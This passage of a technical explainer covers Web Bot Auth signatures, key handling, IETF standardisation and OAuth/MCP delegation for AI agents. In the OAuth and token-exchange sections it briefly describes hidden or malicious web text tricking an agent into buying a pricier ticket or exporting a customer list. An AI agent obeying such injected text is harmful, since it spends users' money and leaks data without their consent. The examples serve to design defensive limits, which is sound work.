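Even a signature that covers the whole request doesn't stop someone from sending an exact copy. This does little harm if the request is a search, but a copied purchase request might buy another ticket. The usual defence is a nonce, a random value that the agent includes in the signature and uses only once. The verifier records each nonce and rejects any request that reuses one. A content delivery network with servers in many cities must therefore keep a shared record that every server can check and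 update immediately. Web Bot Auth makes nonces optional. It is simpler to limit repeats by making signatures expire sooner, but a signature that lasts one minute will expire before it arrives if the agent's clock is two minutes slow.

A nonce also fails in one case that Hoyland and Patton presented to the working group in *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*. Suppose the rail company uses two content delivery networks, A and B, and Alice's request goes to A. If A is dishonest, it can send a copy to B. B accepts the copy as new because the two networks don't share records of the nonces they have seen.

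Hoyland and Patton propose tying the signature to the encrypted connection. Both ends of the connection can derive the same 32-byte value, which no one else knows, and the agent would include it in the signed text. A's connection to B has a different value from Alice's connection to A, so B would reject the copy. But B would also have to reject honest requests sent through a VPN or similar proxy, because the agent's connection ends at the proxy and a second one runs from there to the site. Hoyland and Patton had no solution for this.

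They also asked the group whether preventing replay is worth the work. In their example, a site charges bots two cents a request, and a dishonest cloud provider could replay requests to run up an operator's bill. At that price, 10,000 copies of Alice's search would cost her operator $200. Replay would do much less damage where sites use signatures only to sort their traffic. For those sites, a signature that covers the method and path and expires after a few minutes is probably enough.

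### Replacing a key and withdrawing one

To make a planned key replacement, the operator adds the new key to its directory before using it and deletes the old one once it is no longer needed. Verifiers that refresh their copies of the directory while both keys are listed can check signatures made with either. The sample key in the draft has start and end dates 30 days apart.

Theft is harder to deal with because verifiers can keep accepting a stolen key after the operator deletes its public half from the directory. Suppose someone steals the private key of Alice's operator, and the operator deletes the public key at 9:00 on Monday. The response containing the draft's sample directory includes `max-age=86400`, which lets verifiers use their copy for one day. With that setting, a content delivery network that downloaded the directory at 8:55 on Monday can accept the stolen key until 8:55 on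 Tuesday.

The operator can't tell verifiers to refresh sooner. The protocol works without any prior arrangement between operators and sites, so an operator has no list of the sites that hold its keys, and the draft defines no message for withdrawing a key. The operator can only delete the key from the directory, which Meunier and Major say isn't revocation. They describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster. Short lifetimes limit the use of captured signatures, but a thief with the private key can make new signatures with any dates. A short `max-age`, set in advance, is a more useful precaution against key theft. However, it makes verifiers download the directory more often and shortens the time they can rely on stored copies if the directory goes offline.

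If the verifier reaches the directory and the key is missing, it replaces its old copy with the new file and stops accepting the key. The verifier must not discard its copy just because it can't reach the directory. Otherwise a brief fault at agent.example would disable the operator's keys everywhere.

Some verifiers may get keys from a list that another company compiles, much as they now get lists of IP addresses. This adds a further delay, because a deleted key stays on the list until the compiler publishes a new one. To show that the keys came from agent.example, the operator's server can sign the directory file with each key in it, covering the domain and a hash of the file's contents. If the list includes that signature and it hasn't expired, a verifier may attribute requests to agent.example. Otherwise, the verifier can still use the key to check signatures, but may identify the sender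 only by the key's hash.

### Two signatures on one request

Some operators rent cloud browsers from other companies, so Alice's agent may not send its own requests. Meunier and Major give an example in which both the operator and the browser company sign each request. Each of the three headers then has two entries, one labelled `agent` and the other `browser`.

The agent signs the request's method, domain and path, along with the address of its keys. One second later, according to the `created` times, the browser signs the same three parts, the address of its own keys and the agent's three signature headers. The site checks each signature separately, with a key from a different address.

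If both are valid, they show only that the browser company forwarded a request that included the agent's signature. The company might have copied that signature from somewhere else, so they don't show that the agent had authorised the company to forward it, or that Alice had authorised either of them. Meunier and Major expect a separate specification to deal with delegation. Their example also omits `expires`, which the draft requires in every signature, so code that copied it unchanged wouldn't comply with the draft.

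The draft requires the second signer, here the browser, to cover every component that the first signer covered, because a signature over another signature proves little. If the browser signed only the agent's three headers, someone could copy them and the browser's signature from a search for trains to a booking. The agent's signature would fail because the method and path had changed, but the browser's would still be valid. A site that checked only the browser's signature might then assume that the agent had approved the booking.

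Backman and colleagues describe a subtler attack on the same weakness. With some algorithms, an attacker can construct a new key that makes the bytes of an existing signature valid for a different message. The bytes alone therefore don't establish which message or whose key the second signer meant.

If the browser has to change something the agent signed, such as the path, its own signature must not cover the agent's signature. The browser signs the changed request and leaves the agent's headers in place, so the site receives one valid signature and one invalid one. If the site rejected all such requests, an attacker able to alter traffic could block a genuine request by adding a bad signature to it. Backman and colleagues suggest that a site that needs only one valid signature can discard the others before going further.

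### Signature size and quantum computers

Ed25519 and the other signature algorithms in common use would not withstand a large quantum computer. The US standards agency NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-DSA, whose smallest version is ML-DSA-44. Its signatures are nearly 38 times as long as Ed25519's:

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| The same as text in the `Signature` header | 88 characters | 3,228 characters |
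| Two signatures, from an agent and a remote browser | 176 characters | 6,456 characters |
| One signature on each of 50 requests | 4,400 characters | 161,400 characters |

A page that makes the browser fetch 50 files would thus require uploading about 160 kilobytes of signatures. This is tolerable for one shopper, but becomes a noticeable burden for an operator with a million agents and for the sites that receive the traffic.

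Larger signatures also make it more tempting to reuse one signature across requests. Newer versions of HTTP compress headers, so a sender can transmit a repeated value once per connection and refer back to it afterwards. An agent that reuses one signature for 50 requests sends it in full once, while an agent that signs each path separately sends 50 full signatures. Reuse saves about four kilobytes with Ed25519 and 158 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44. But a thief could reuse the signature too, and Meunier and Major warn operators against widening a signature's scope to save bytes. Their draft mentions another option, in which the site checks one signature and then issues a session token for later requests. This also saves computation, though a thief could steal the token instead.

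Operators can't yet make the change while following the draft, which restricts the keys in a directory to algorithms on an official list kept by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). IANA's *HTTP Message Signature* (2023), last updated on 20 July 2026, contains six algorithms: two forms of RSA, two of ECDSA, Ed25519 and HMAC. The first five are vulnerable to quantum computers. The draft bans HMAC because both sides share the same secret, so any site able to check a signature could also forge one.

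Other parts of internet security are further along. The IETF's *Use of ML-DSA in TLS 1.3* (2026) describes how servers can use the algorithm when they set up an encrypted connection, and the IETF's *ML-DSA in Certificates* (2025) describes how to use it in the certificates that identify servers. The mailing-list thread *ML-DSA algorithm identifiers assigned* records that IANA assigned ML-DSA identifiers for another family of signature formats in April 2025, at a working group's request. RFC 9421 lets applications use algorithms from a related registry for signed JSON, but Web Bot Auth's restriction rules this out.

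Operators therefore can't put ML-DSA keys in their directories until IANA adds a new entry to its list. Adding one requires only a public specification and review by the registry's two experts.

Switching to a new algorithm is, in one respect, less urgent for request signatures than for encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once the encryption can be broken. A signature on a train search is useless after a few hours, so an attacker would gain nothing by forging one in 2030 with a 2026 date. Operators only need to switch before forgery becomes practical, but verifiers have to support the new algorithm first.

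The switch can follow the procedure for replacing any key. Alice's operator would publish an ML-DSA key next to its Ed25519 key, wait until verifiers can use it, and then delete the old one. Until the deletion reaches a verifier, a forger who can break Ed25519 can still impersonate the operator to that verifier. The rail company would identify the operator as agent.example throughout the switch.

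## Who signs and who checks, and where implementations disagree

Companies were signing requests more than a year before the IETF group adopted a draft. Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, announced the first two drafts on a mailing list on 15 April 2025, and Cloudflare promoted the proposal publicly on 15 May. In the discussion there, Meunier said that HTTP message signatures suited a first attempt because it was uncertain which parts of a request agents should sign. The method lets implementers choose which parts to sign, which has made it easier for implementations to diverge.

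### Cloudflare's two programmes

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme, a list of automated clients it has vetted. The same day it opened a private test of a system that charges crawlers for pages. Rijo connects the two, because Cloudflare can't charge a crawler without knowing whose it is.

A second category, "signed agents", followed on 28 August. Lee explains that users generally direct these agents, the agents' infrastructure signs their requests, and the agents comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two cloud browser services, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

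Signed agents and verified bots differ in who directs the client. Cloudflare's cloud browser service, Browser Rendering, is a signed agent because its customers decide which pages it opens. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on the same service but is a verified bot because Cloudflare directs it. The scanner has its own signature, so sites can tell its requests from those of Browser Rendering customers.

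Being on either list doesn't guarantee access. Cloudflare always gives Browser Rendering a bot score of 1, which means the traffic is certainly automated. If the rail company blocked all traffic with low scores, it would have to make an exception for signed agents before Alice's agent could get in.

Cloudflare also requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified, according to Rijo. Web Bot Auth itself doesn't require this. Suppose Alice's operator publishes its keys at agent.example and signs correctly, but hasn't registered. A rail company that ran its own verifier could recognise agent.example on the first request, but Cloudflare would not yet count the agent as verified.

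### Other signers

Several large companies now sign at least some of their agents' requests:

| Company | What it signs | Date | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Browser Rendering | From May 2025 | Customers direct the browsers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | By 4 August 2025 | Gives chatgpt.com as its domain |
| Google | Some Google-Agent requests | By 4 May 2026 | Experimental; gives agent.bot.goog as its domain |
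| Amazon | Browsers in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents | By September 2026 | One key for the service; separate customer keys planned |
| Meta | Some requests from Muse and the crawler Meta-WebIndexer | From about 12 October 2026 | No announcement |

Google advises sites to keep using address and DNS checks by default and to treat signatures as extra evidence. Meta's documentation describes only address checks. Rijo reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who noticed Meta's signatures, thinks the first signed requests may have used the name Meta-ExternalTest, which isn't among the clients Meta lists.

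The share of agent traffic that carries a signature is not well established. Google signs "a subset" of requests, and Segura gave no count or percentage for Meta's. Cloudflare Radar shows the traffic of each agent that Cloudflare recognises, but calculating the share would also require the total for all agents, including unlabelled ones. Sites can only estimate that total.

If Alice's operator rents a browser from AgentCore and adds no signature of its own, Amazon's single key lets the rail company verify that the request came from Amazon's service, but not which customer sent it. A scraper's requests through the same service would be signed with the same key, so blocking that key would also block Alice.

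Google's reCAPTCHA team, which builds tools for telling people from bots, raised this problem at an IETF meeting in July 2025. In *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), Google asks for a way to separate the traffic of each user or customer behind a platform without learning who they are, so that a few abusers don't get everyone else penalised. A partial answer appeared in November 2026. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports that sites can now act against one account behind a shared agent using a value called a Hashed User ID.

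### The IETF timetable

The July 2025 meeting, held in Madrid, was a preparatory session to discuss whether the IETF should take on the work. The IETF formed the working group on 23 October. Its charter, in IETF's *WG Action* (2025), covers sites meant mainly for people, and includes both crawlers and agents that act for users. It excludes APIs, checks on the user's identity, and methods of detecting bots that don't identify themselves. The charter also set three target dates for sending documents to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which reviews and approves standards:

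| Document | Target | Position on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard for authenticating bots | April 2026 | Adopted as a working group draft |
| A standard for giving sites more information about a bot | April 2026 | Proposal by Guerreiro and colleagues, not adopted |
| Advice on running the system | August 2026 | No separate document adopted; some advice in an appendix to the first |

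Adoption means a group has agreed to work on a text, and it usually comes well before the steering group's review. The first document reached this early stage almost five months after the group had planned to finish it.

The delay began with a dispute over the group's purpose. The group met in Montréal on 4 November 2025, twelve days after it was formed. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to discussing solutions before the group had defined the problem. Campbell also suggested that certificates presented when a client connects would use fewer resources than signing requests. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations, and co-chair David Schinazi acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

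In its agenda for 22 July 2026, the IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes for Meunier's signatures and 40 for a competing system designed by Rescorla and Richard Barnes. That system, described in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would let a site separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit their request rates without tying any request to a particular sender. The group adopted the signature draft six weeks after that meeting.

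The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. It is unclear whether the group decided anything there about the draft or its overdue dates.

### One request, two results

Software written for different versions of the draft can disagree about the same request. Early versions defined the `Signature-Agent` header, which gives the location of the keys, as a single address in quotation marks. Meunier and Major later changed it to a dictionary, a list of labelled values, in which each signature on a request can have its own address. Operators must now send the dictionary form, but some still send the old one, which verifiers may accept or reject.

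Suppose Alice's operator hasn't updated its software since 2025. Her search for trains includes these headers, with the key's hash shortened:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent")
    ;created=1700000000;expires=1700000060
    ;keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:Xb41mQ...:
```

The signature is mathematically correct, and the key is in the directory at agent.example. Verifier A accepts both forms, while verifier B accepts only the dictionary:

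| Step | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Read `Signature-Agent` | Sees a quotation mark at the start and treats the value as the old form | Fails to read the value as a dictionary |
| Find the key | Downloads the directory from agent.example and finds the key | Has no usable address |
| Rebuild the signed text | Includes the header exactly as it arrived | Doesn't reach this step |
| Result | Verified | Error 400, or an unverified request |

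Both verifiers comply with the draft. In the third step, Verifier A must not convert the header to the new form before rebuilding the text, because the operator signed the old form and the converted text wouldn't match.

If the operator updates its software, its requests will pass at verifier B but may fail at a third verifier that supports only the old form. The operator can't solve this by sending both forms in one request, because HTTP software may combine two headers of the same name into one comma-separated value, which would match neither form.

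Labels are another source of disagreement. The current draft requires a signature to cover the address with the same label. But two of the draft's sample signatures for testing software are labelled `sig2` and cover an address labelled `agent2`. A verifier that enforced the rule would reject these samples, while one that used whichever address the signature covered would accept them.

An intermediary can create the same mismatch by relabelling a signature, which RFC 9421 allows because the signature's label isn't part of the signed text. The address's label is part of that text, so changing it to match would invalidate the signature.

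### Algorithms, expiry times, nonces and proxies

Two verifiers that read the headers the same way can still have different rules for accepting a signature. The draft doesn't name an algorithm that every verifier must support, though it includes sample signatures made with Ed25519 and one form of RSA. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a blog post critical of Cloudflare, describes Cloudflare's version as having "one algorithm path". An operator that chose a different algorithm could comply with the draft and still fail Cloudflare's check.

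Verifiers also set their own limits on how long a signature may last. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, compared with the draft's maximum of 24 hours, because it doesn't check for reused nonces. A verifier with a five-minute limit would reject the draft's own three-hour sample signature even if it arrived immediately.

Nonce checks can cause an honest agent's retry to be rejected after a connection fails. Suppose the rail company receives Alice's search, but the connection drops before her agent gets the results, and the agent resends the request with the same signature. Cloudflare doesn't check nonces, so the repeated nonce wouldn't cause a rejection. A stricter verifier could return error 429, "Too Many Requests", and ask for a new signature. The search would then fail unless the agent's software could sign the request again, so operators should create a new signature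 for every retry.

The rail company could get two results for one request within its own systems. Its content delivery network receives a request for rail.example, checks the signature and forwards the request under an internal name, such as web3.internal. If the company's server checks the signature again, it rebuilds the signed text with the internal name, so the check fails.

Meunier and Major describe two ways around this. The network can leave every signed part unchanged, or it can verify the signature and pass the result to the server over a trusted channel. If the result travels in an ordinary header, the server must refuse connections that bypass the network, just as it must when it relies on a header for the visitor's IP address.

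### Cards and registries

A valid signature gives the rail company a web address, which may mean nothing to the company if the operator is new. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that operators describe their agents in a file called a Signature Agent Card. A card for Alice's agent might contain:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/card",
  "client_name": "Example Agent",
  "contacts": ["mailto:help@agent.example"],
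  "jwks_uri": "https://agent.example/keys.json",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "expected-user-agent": "Mozilla/5.0 ExampleAgent",
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps",
    "ips_uri": "https://agent.example/ips.json"
  }
}
```

`fetcher` means users initiate the requests; the alternative, `crawler`, means the software scans sites on its own. The next line gives an average of 10 requests a second and a maximum of 100. A card can also state the agent's purpose, the content it looks for, the name that identifies it in robots.txt and the robots.txt rules it follows. Almost every field is optional.

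If Alice's agent puts the card's address in `Signature-Agent`, with the type `cimd`, the rail company can learn about an agent it has never encountered:

1. It downloads the card and checks that `client_id` is identical to the address it used.
2. It downloads the keys from the address in `jwks_uri`.
3. It checks the signature on Alice's request.
4. If the signature is valid, it can use the rest of the card to choose a rate limit or find someone to contact about a fault.

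A site can also collect cards from a registry before any of the agents visit. Under the proposal, a registry is a text file with one entry per line, usually the address of a card. Anyone can publish one, for instance on GitHub or an ordinary web server, and restrict who may read it. Cloudflare published the first version of the format with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore on 30 October 2025. Rijo says it is meant for finding the keys of the next million agents, not just the first ten.

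A registry can change after a site has downloaded it. Sites can check periodically for a new version, or the registry's publisher can send them a signed notice of each addition and removal. The notice doesn't replace the registry, so after a removal notice, a site should download the whole file again to confirm the change.

The format has no field for why an agent is on the list or who checked it. A registry might accept every applicant or admit only operators that have passed an audit, so the rail company would need to know each publisher's policy. The card is also the operator's own description, so the company would have to measure whether the agent stays below 100 requests a second. The June 2026 version of the draft doesn't settle a format for expected request rates or for how a site can ask an agent to slow down.

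### Who decides which agents count

Anyone can publish keys or a registry, but many sites leave bot checks to a company such as Cloudflare, whose choices apply across a large part of the web. Agent Community argues that this gives Cloudflare too much control. To join Cloudflare's programmes, operators must apply, follow its policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes entries when their traffic stops and restores them when it resumes. Agent Community accepts that these rules help Cloudflare's customers trust the lists, but objects that they put new or specialised agents at a disadvantage. The traffic minimum is particularly hard for a new agent to meet, because it may need recognition before sites will let it build up traffic.

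At the Montréal meeting, Daniel Gillmor raised a related worry. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, might use a bot to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it different prices or block it. Gillmor expected sites and undeclared bots to continue their contest whatever the group did, which would leave Web Bot Auth as "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper urged the group to focus on well-behaved independent operators with few resources, since commercial ones would manage anyway.

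Noble (2026) wrote *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Noble defends the use of automated tools to access public information as a central benefit of an open internet, and says these tools help people preserve and analyse what is online.

Cloudflare's staff answered some of this in Montréal. According to the IETF minutes, Meunier said the proposal was also meant to get bots fair access to the internet, since their traffic patterns differ from people's. Mark Nottingham, also of Cloudflare, saw advantages in identifying bots but acknowledged a risk of centralisation, because established bots build up reputations. Lee writes of the company's own programmes that customers had asked for an easier way to admit particular agents while blocking harmful ones. Operators can apply through a form, and anyone can read the resulting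 directory.

The objection applies more to Cloudflare's programmes than to the protocol. A site can check signatures itself, and DataDome already validates Meta's signatures for its own customers, so Cloudflare isn't the only company that can vet agents. But if several companies do the vetting, a small operator could have to apply to each one. Browserbase, one of Cloudflare's first partners, says its signature, like a passport, is only as useful as the number of partners that accept it, and that developing those partnerships is its job. Alice's operator may not have the staff to do the same.

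Shared registries could reduce that work if the large networks agreed to use lists they don't control, but the proposal doesn't require them to. Under its charter, the group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the web's openness in the operational advice that was due in August 2026. On 5 November, Cloudflare introduced what it calls a collaborative approach to agent traffic. Rijo reports that a new coalition will take agent identity to the IETF, but its members are unnamed, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it includes any small operators.

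## API calls: showing which user an agent serves and what it may do

When Alice's agent calls the rail company's API, a Web Bot Auth signature identifies agent.example, but not which of its users, perhaps millions, the call is for. The company needs to know whose account the call concerns to apply Alice's railcard discount, and it may want evidence that she agreed to the purchase before it sells a ticket. Agents often have no way to supply either. According to Agent Community, the challenges that sites use against abusive bots also stop agents that a user has properly authorised, because these agents cannot show whom they serve.

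With delegation, Alice gives the agent a limited grant that the rail company's site can check, instead of her password. If she shared her password, the company would see a normal login, and the agent could do anything she can, including changing her address or cancelling her other bookings. The usual tool for delegation is OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect an app to their calendar without telling the app their password.

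### An OAuth grant for one ticket

Suppose the rail company runs an authorisation server at login.rail.example, which logs customers in and issues tokens, and an API at api.rail.example. Alice's operator registered its software with the company earlier and received a client ID. The grant then takes six steps:

1. The operator's software generates a random secret and opens login.rail.example in Alice's own browser. The link contains the client ID, the permission the agent wants, a hash of the secret and the address to return to.
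2. Alice logs in. Her password goes to the rail company and never reaches the agent.
3. The rail company shows her which software is asking and what it wants to do, and she agrees.
4. The authorisation server sends her browser back to agent.example with a code that works once.
5. The operator's server sends the code and the secret to login.rail.example, which checks the secret against the hash from the first step and returns an access token. Someone who had captured only the code couldn't complete this step.
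6. The agent sends the token with each API call. The API checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether it permits the action.

The permission in the first step is usually a "scope", a short string such as `tickets:buy`, which has no room for Alice's £60 limit. An OAuth extension, RFC 9396, lets the software ask for something more exact:

```
{
  "type": "rail_booking",
  "actions": ["buy"],
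  "from": "york",
  "to": "edinburgh",
  "arrive_before": "2026-12-11T12:00:00Z",
  "tickets": 1,
  "max_price": "60.00 GBP"
}
```

If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into ordering a £90 ticket, the API can now refuse. The API also has to record that the first purchase uses up the grant. Otherwise, an agent that ordered three £52 tickets by mistake would spend £156, because each ticket is within the limit.

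RFC 9396 standardises the structure of a permission request but leaves most of the fields to each API's designers. The rail company might call the limit `max_price` and an airline might call it `budget`, so an operator would have to learn each site's field names. Narrow grants also require more consent screens, and a user who sees dozens of them a day is likely to approve them without reading them.

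*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends checking the operator's signature, then the user's permission, then the service's own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before any irreversible action. The last check matters most when an agent sends no token. For example, many sites offer no API for purchases, so the agent logs in and clicks through the pages as Alice would.

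### Naming the user and the agent in one token

In the grant above, the rail company knows which operator's software received the token because it issued that software's client ID. This information is easily lost when the request reaches other systems. If the API passes Alice's booking to a seat-reservation system with a token that names only her, that system's log shows Alice reserving a seat but not which software acted for her.

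*Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's token to call the company's customer database. A malicious web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list. The security log records this as a legitimate export run by a legitimate employee at 2 a.m., with no sign that software acted unattended.

OAuth has had a remedy since January 2020, when the IETF published RFC 8693 on token exchange. The agent's software sends the authorisation server one token that stands for Alice and another that identifies the agent. The server checks both and issues a new token that names both. Its contents might be:

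```
{
  "iss": "https://login.rail.example",
  "aud": "https://api.rail.example",
  "sub": "user-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example" },
  "scope": "tickets:buy",
  "exp": 1796897400
}
```

`iss` is the server that issued the token, and `aud` is the API that should accept it. `sub`, short for "subject", is Alice, identified by her customer number at the rail company. `act` is the actor, the party using the token on her behalf. The token expires at 10:10 on 10 December. Without the `act` line, the API couldn't tell the agent from Alice. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation.

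Darinor writes that most agent software still works by impersonation, but gives no count. Impersonation is easiest to replace inside one company. Block, the payments firm that makes Goose, built a system called User Identity Delegation that lets its internal services evaluate the user, the software acting for that user and the limits of the delegated authority on each request. Block controls all the services that have to understand this information, whereas Alice's operator would need every site to issue and read tokens that carry it.

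`sub` can also identify only one user. OAuth's designers had individual users in mind, but an agent in a group chat may be planning a trip for four people, each with a different railcard and budget. If the operator obtains four tokens, one for each person, its software has to choose the right one for each call, and the rail company can't check that choice.

### Binding the token to a key

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares them to cash. A sender-constrained token works only for the holder of a particular private key. OAuth's main method for this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession).

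The agent's software generates a key pair and proves that it holds the private key when it asks for the token. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key in the token. With every call, the agent then sends the token and a small signed proof:

```
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.rail.example/bookings",
  "iat": 1796896860,
  "jti": "p4Wz81",
  "ath": "Q9sR..."
}
```

The first two fields give the request's method and address. `iat` gives the time, `jti` is a value unique to this proof, and `ath` is a hash of the access token. The proof's header contains the public key. The API checks the signature, confirms that the public key matches the key hash in the token, and compares the other fields with the request. A thief who finds the token in a log can't make a new proof without the private key.

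The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where the order usually goes, or the part of the address after a question mark. A machine that decrypts the traffic could change an order from one ticket to five without invalidating the proof. HTTP message signatures could prevent this by covering a hash of the body. Flanagan reports that on 14 September the IETF's OAuth group discussed a proposal to use them for this purpose, but cautions that discussion there doesn't amount to acceptance. An operator that already signs requests for Web Bot Auth could presumably reuse much of its code.

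Neither method helps if a malicious page has tricked the agent, and neither does a Web Bot Auth signature. Only the limits set by the grant or the site restrict the damage.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data. A service runs an MCP server, which lists the actions it offers, and the agent's software acts as the client. If the rail company ran one at mcp.rail.example, the protocol's November 2025 specification would have Alice's agent gain access as follows:

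1. The agent calls the server without a token and gets error 401, "Unauthorized", with the address of a metadata file.
2. The file names the rail company's authorisation server.
3. The agent's software identifies itself. It can use an existing client ID, register on the spot, or give the web address of a file that describes it. Web Bot Auth's `cimd` type points to the same kind of file.
4. Alice logs in and consents, as in any OAuth grant. The request names mcp.rail.example as the intended recipient of the token.
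5. The agent sends the token with every later request, and the server must check that the token was meant for it.

The specification forbids an MCP server from forwarding the agent's token to another API. Suppose Alice's agent uses a travel company's MCP server, which in turn calls a rail company's API. If the server passed on the agent's token, the rail company would receive a token meant for the travel company and couldn't tell which company was calling. The travel company has to obtain a separate token for that call.

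The third step solves a problem for agents, which may first encounter a service mid-task, when nobody is around to register them. But MCP doesn't require an `act` claim or a key-bound token, so an ordinary bearer token that names Alice is enough. Authorisation is also optional in MCP. A server on the user's own computer typically takes a password or API key from the machine's settings, and that key identifies only its owner to the service that receives it.

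### Proposals for delegation and agent identity

OAuth's components can express most of what the rail company wants to know, but few systems combine them. Several proposals would combine them, and they differ in how much change they require from others.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a credential, issued by the user, that contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions, information about the user, and signatures over all of these. The design builds on OpenID Connect, the login layer on top of OAuth, so a company that already logs Alice in could also vouch for her here. The paper also proposes that users state permissions in ordinary language, which software would turn into precise, auditable rules. For Alice, "get me there before noon for under £60" would become something like the structured grant above. The translation is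 the risky part, since a model could apply "before noon" to the departure time instead of the arrival time, and the site would then enforce the wrong rule.

Two unrelated IETF drafts share the name AAuth. Dick Hardt's version gives each agent its own identity and key. The agent signs every request instead of presenting a bearer token, and doesn't have to register with each site first. A server that represents the user handles consent and can issue a token that ties together the user, the agent and the site. Hardt's draft uses the `Signature-Key` header that he and Meunier proposed for carrying keys. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's AAuth is narrower, extending OAuth for agents that talk to people by phone or text message. A caller has no browser page for logging in and consenting, and a model that gets the caller's details wrong could gain access to another customer's account. Their draft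 is meant to let such an agent get a token without that risk.

The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) works on credentials that identify running programs, which it calls "workloads". Sheffer's draft on signing requests between services is part of this work. A booking agent might receive a short-lived credential for `spiffe://agent.example/booking/41`, which names one running copy. That makes a fault easier to trace, but it doesn't identify Alice, so the agent would still need a token from her.

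| Proposal | What it adds | Who must adopt it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A credential linking user, agent and permissions | Login providers, operators and sites | Research paper, with no standard behind it |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Agents with their own keys, and a server that acts for the user | Operators, sites and whoever runs the users' servers | Submitted to the IETF by an individual |
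| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | OAuth for conversations by phone or text | Authorisation servers and operators of such agents | Submitted to the IETF by individuals |
| WIMSE | Credentials for each running program | Operators, and services that accept the credentials | The group has adopted general drafts; work specific to AI agents began as individual submissions |

An individual's draft has no standing at the IETF until a group adopts it. Hardt's design depends the most on other people adopting it, because sites gain little from supporting it until operators do, and operators gain little until sites do. Extensions to OAuth are easier to adopt, since sites that already run an authorisation server can add one feature at a time. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic has beta support for Workload Authorization Grant, a proposed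 OAuth extension that lets agents request access to services.

### Cloudflare's position and the Hashed User ID

Cloudflare considers the same gap from the site's point of view. Its paper of 5 November 2026, by Bryan Becker, covers agents that run in an operator's cloud, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, and treats agents on the user's device separately. Becker counts 14 problems that these cloud agents create for sites. Rijo says sites now suffer harms such as disputed orders, misused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing an ad.

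Proxies and VPNs have long hidden users from sites. Sites could once block these tools and ask people to switch them off, but Becker argues that this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". This leads to what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, which holds that the business relationship between user and site, and everyone's security duties, should continue when an intermediary comes between them. Sites should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent as if they had come directly. Sites should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, since an agent can work around the clock and in parallel.

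Taken literally, the principle also limits sites. A person can look up train times without saying who they are, so preserving that relationship means letting them do the same through an agent. Becker's paper grades user identity on a four-level scale. Some grading does suit the rail company, which doesn't need to know anything about Alice to show her a timetable but must find her account to apply a railcard.

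Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take this work to standards bodies. For now it offers sites a tool that requires nothing from operators, the Hashed User ID. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* describes it as an opaque identifier, unique to one site, that Cloudflare derives from the main credential a user gives when logging in. Cloudflare's launch announcement specifies the username. In simplified form:

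```
ID at rail.example    = hash(secret for rail.example, "alice@mail.example")    = 7c1e...
ID at airline.example = hash(secret for airline.example, "alice@mail.example") = e95b...
```

Any such scheme needs a secret input of this kind, because otherwise anyone could hash a list of known email addresses and look for matches. With different secrets, the rail company and the airline can't tell from the two values that they share a customer. Cloudflare says its other customers can't see a site's user profiles.

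Suppose that three accounts reach the rail company through agent.example one morning:

| Hashed User ID | API calls in an hour | What the account does |
|---|---|---|
| 7c1e... (Alice) | 14 | Searches, then buys one ticket |
| b803... | 9 | Searches |
| 41fa... | 6,200 | Reserves seats and lets the reservations lapse |

All three have the same operator, so blocking agent.example would also block Alice. With the user ID, the company can block only those requests from agent.example that carry the ID 41fa. Blocking the ID alone would also lock the account holder out of the ordinary website, which the company may well prefer in a case of fraud.

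Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) introduced a dashboard for investigating accounts in this way on 2 October. The dashboard is still in early access, for enterprise customers of Cloudflare's bot management who opt in. Cloudflare may not recognise an unusual login page until the site labels it.

The ID depends on a login, so it can't distinguish between users who browse without an account. It identifies an account, not a person, so someone the company blocks can register again with another email address. It also doesn't show what the user has allowed the agent to do. The rail company would learn that user 7c1e had ordered a ticket through agent.example, but not that she had set a limit of £60.

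### Where subagents break the trail

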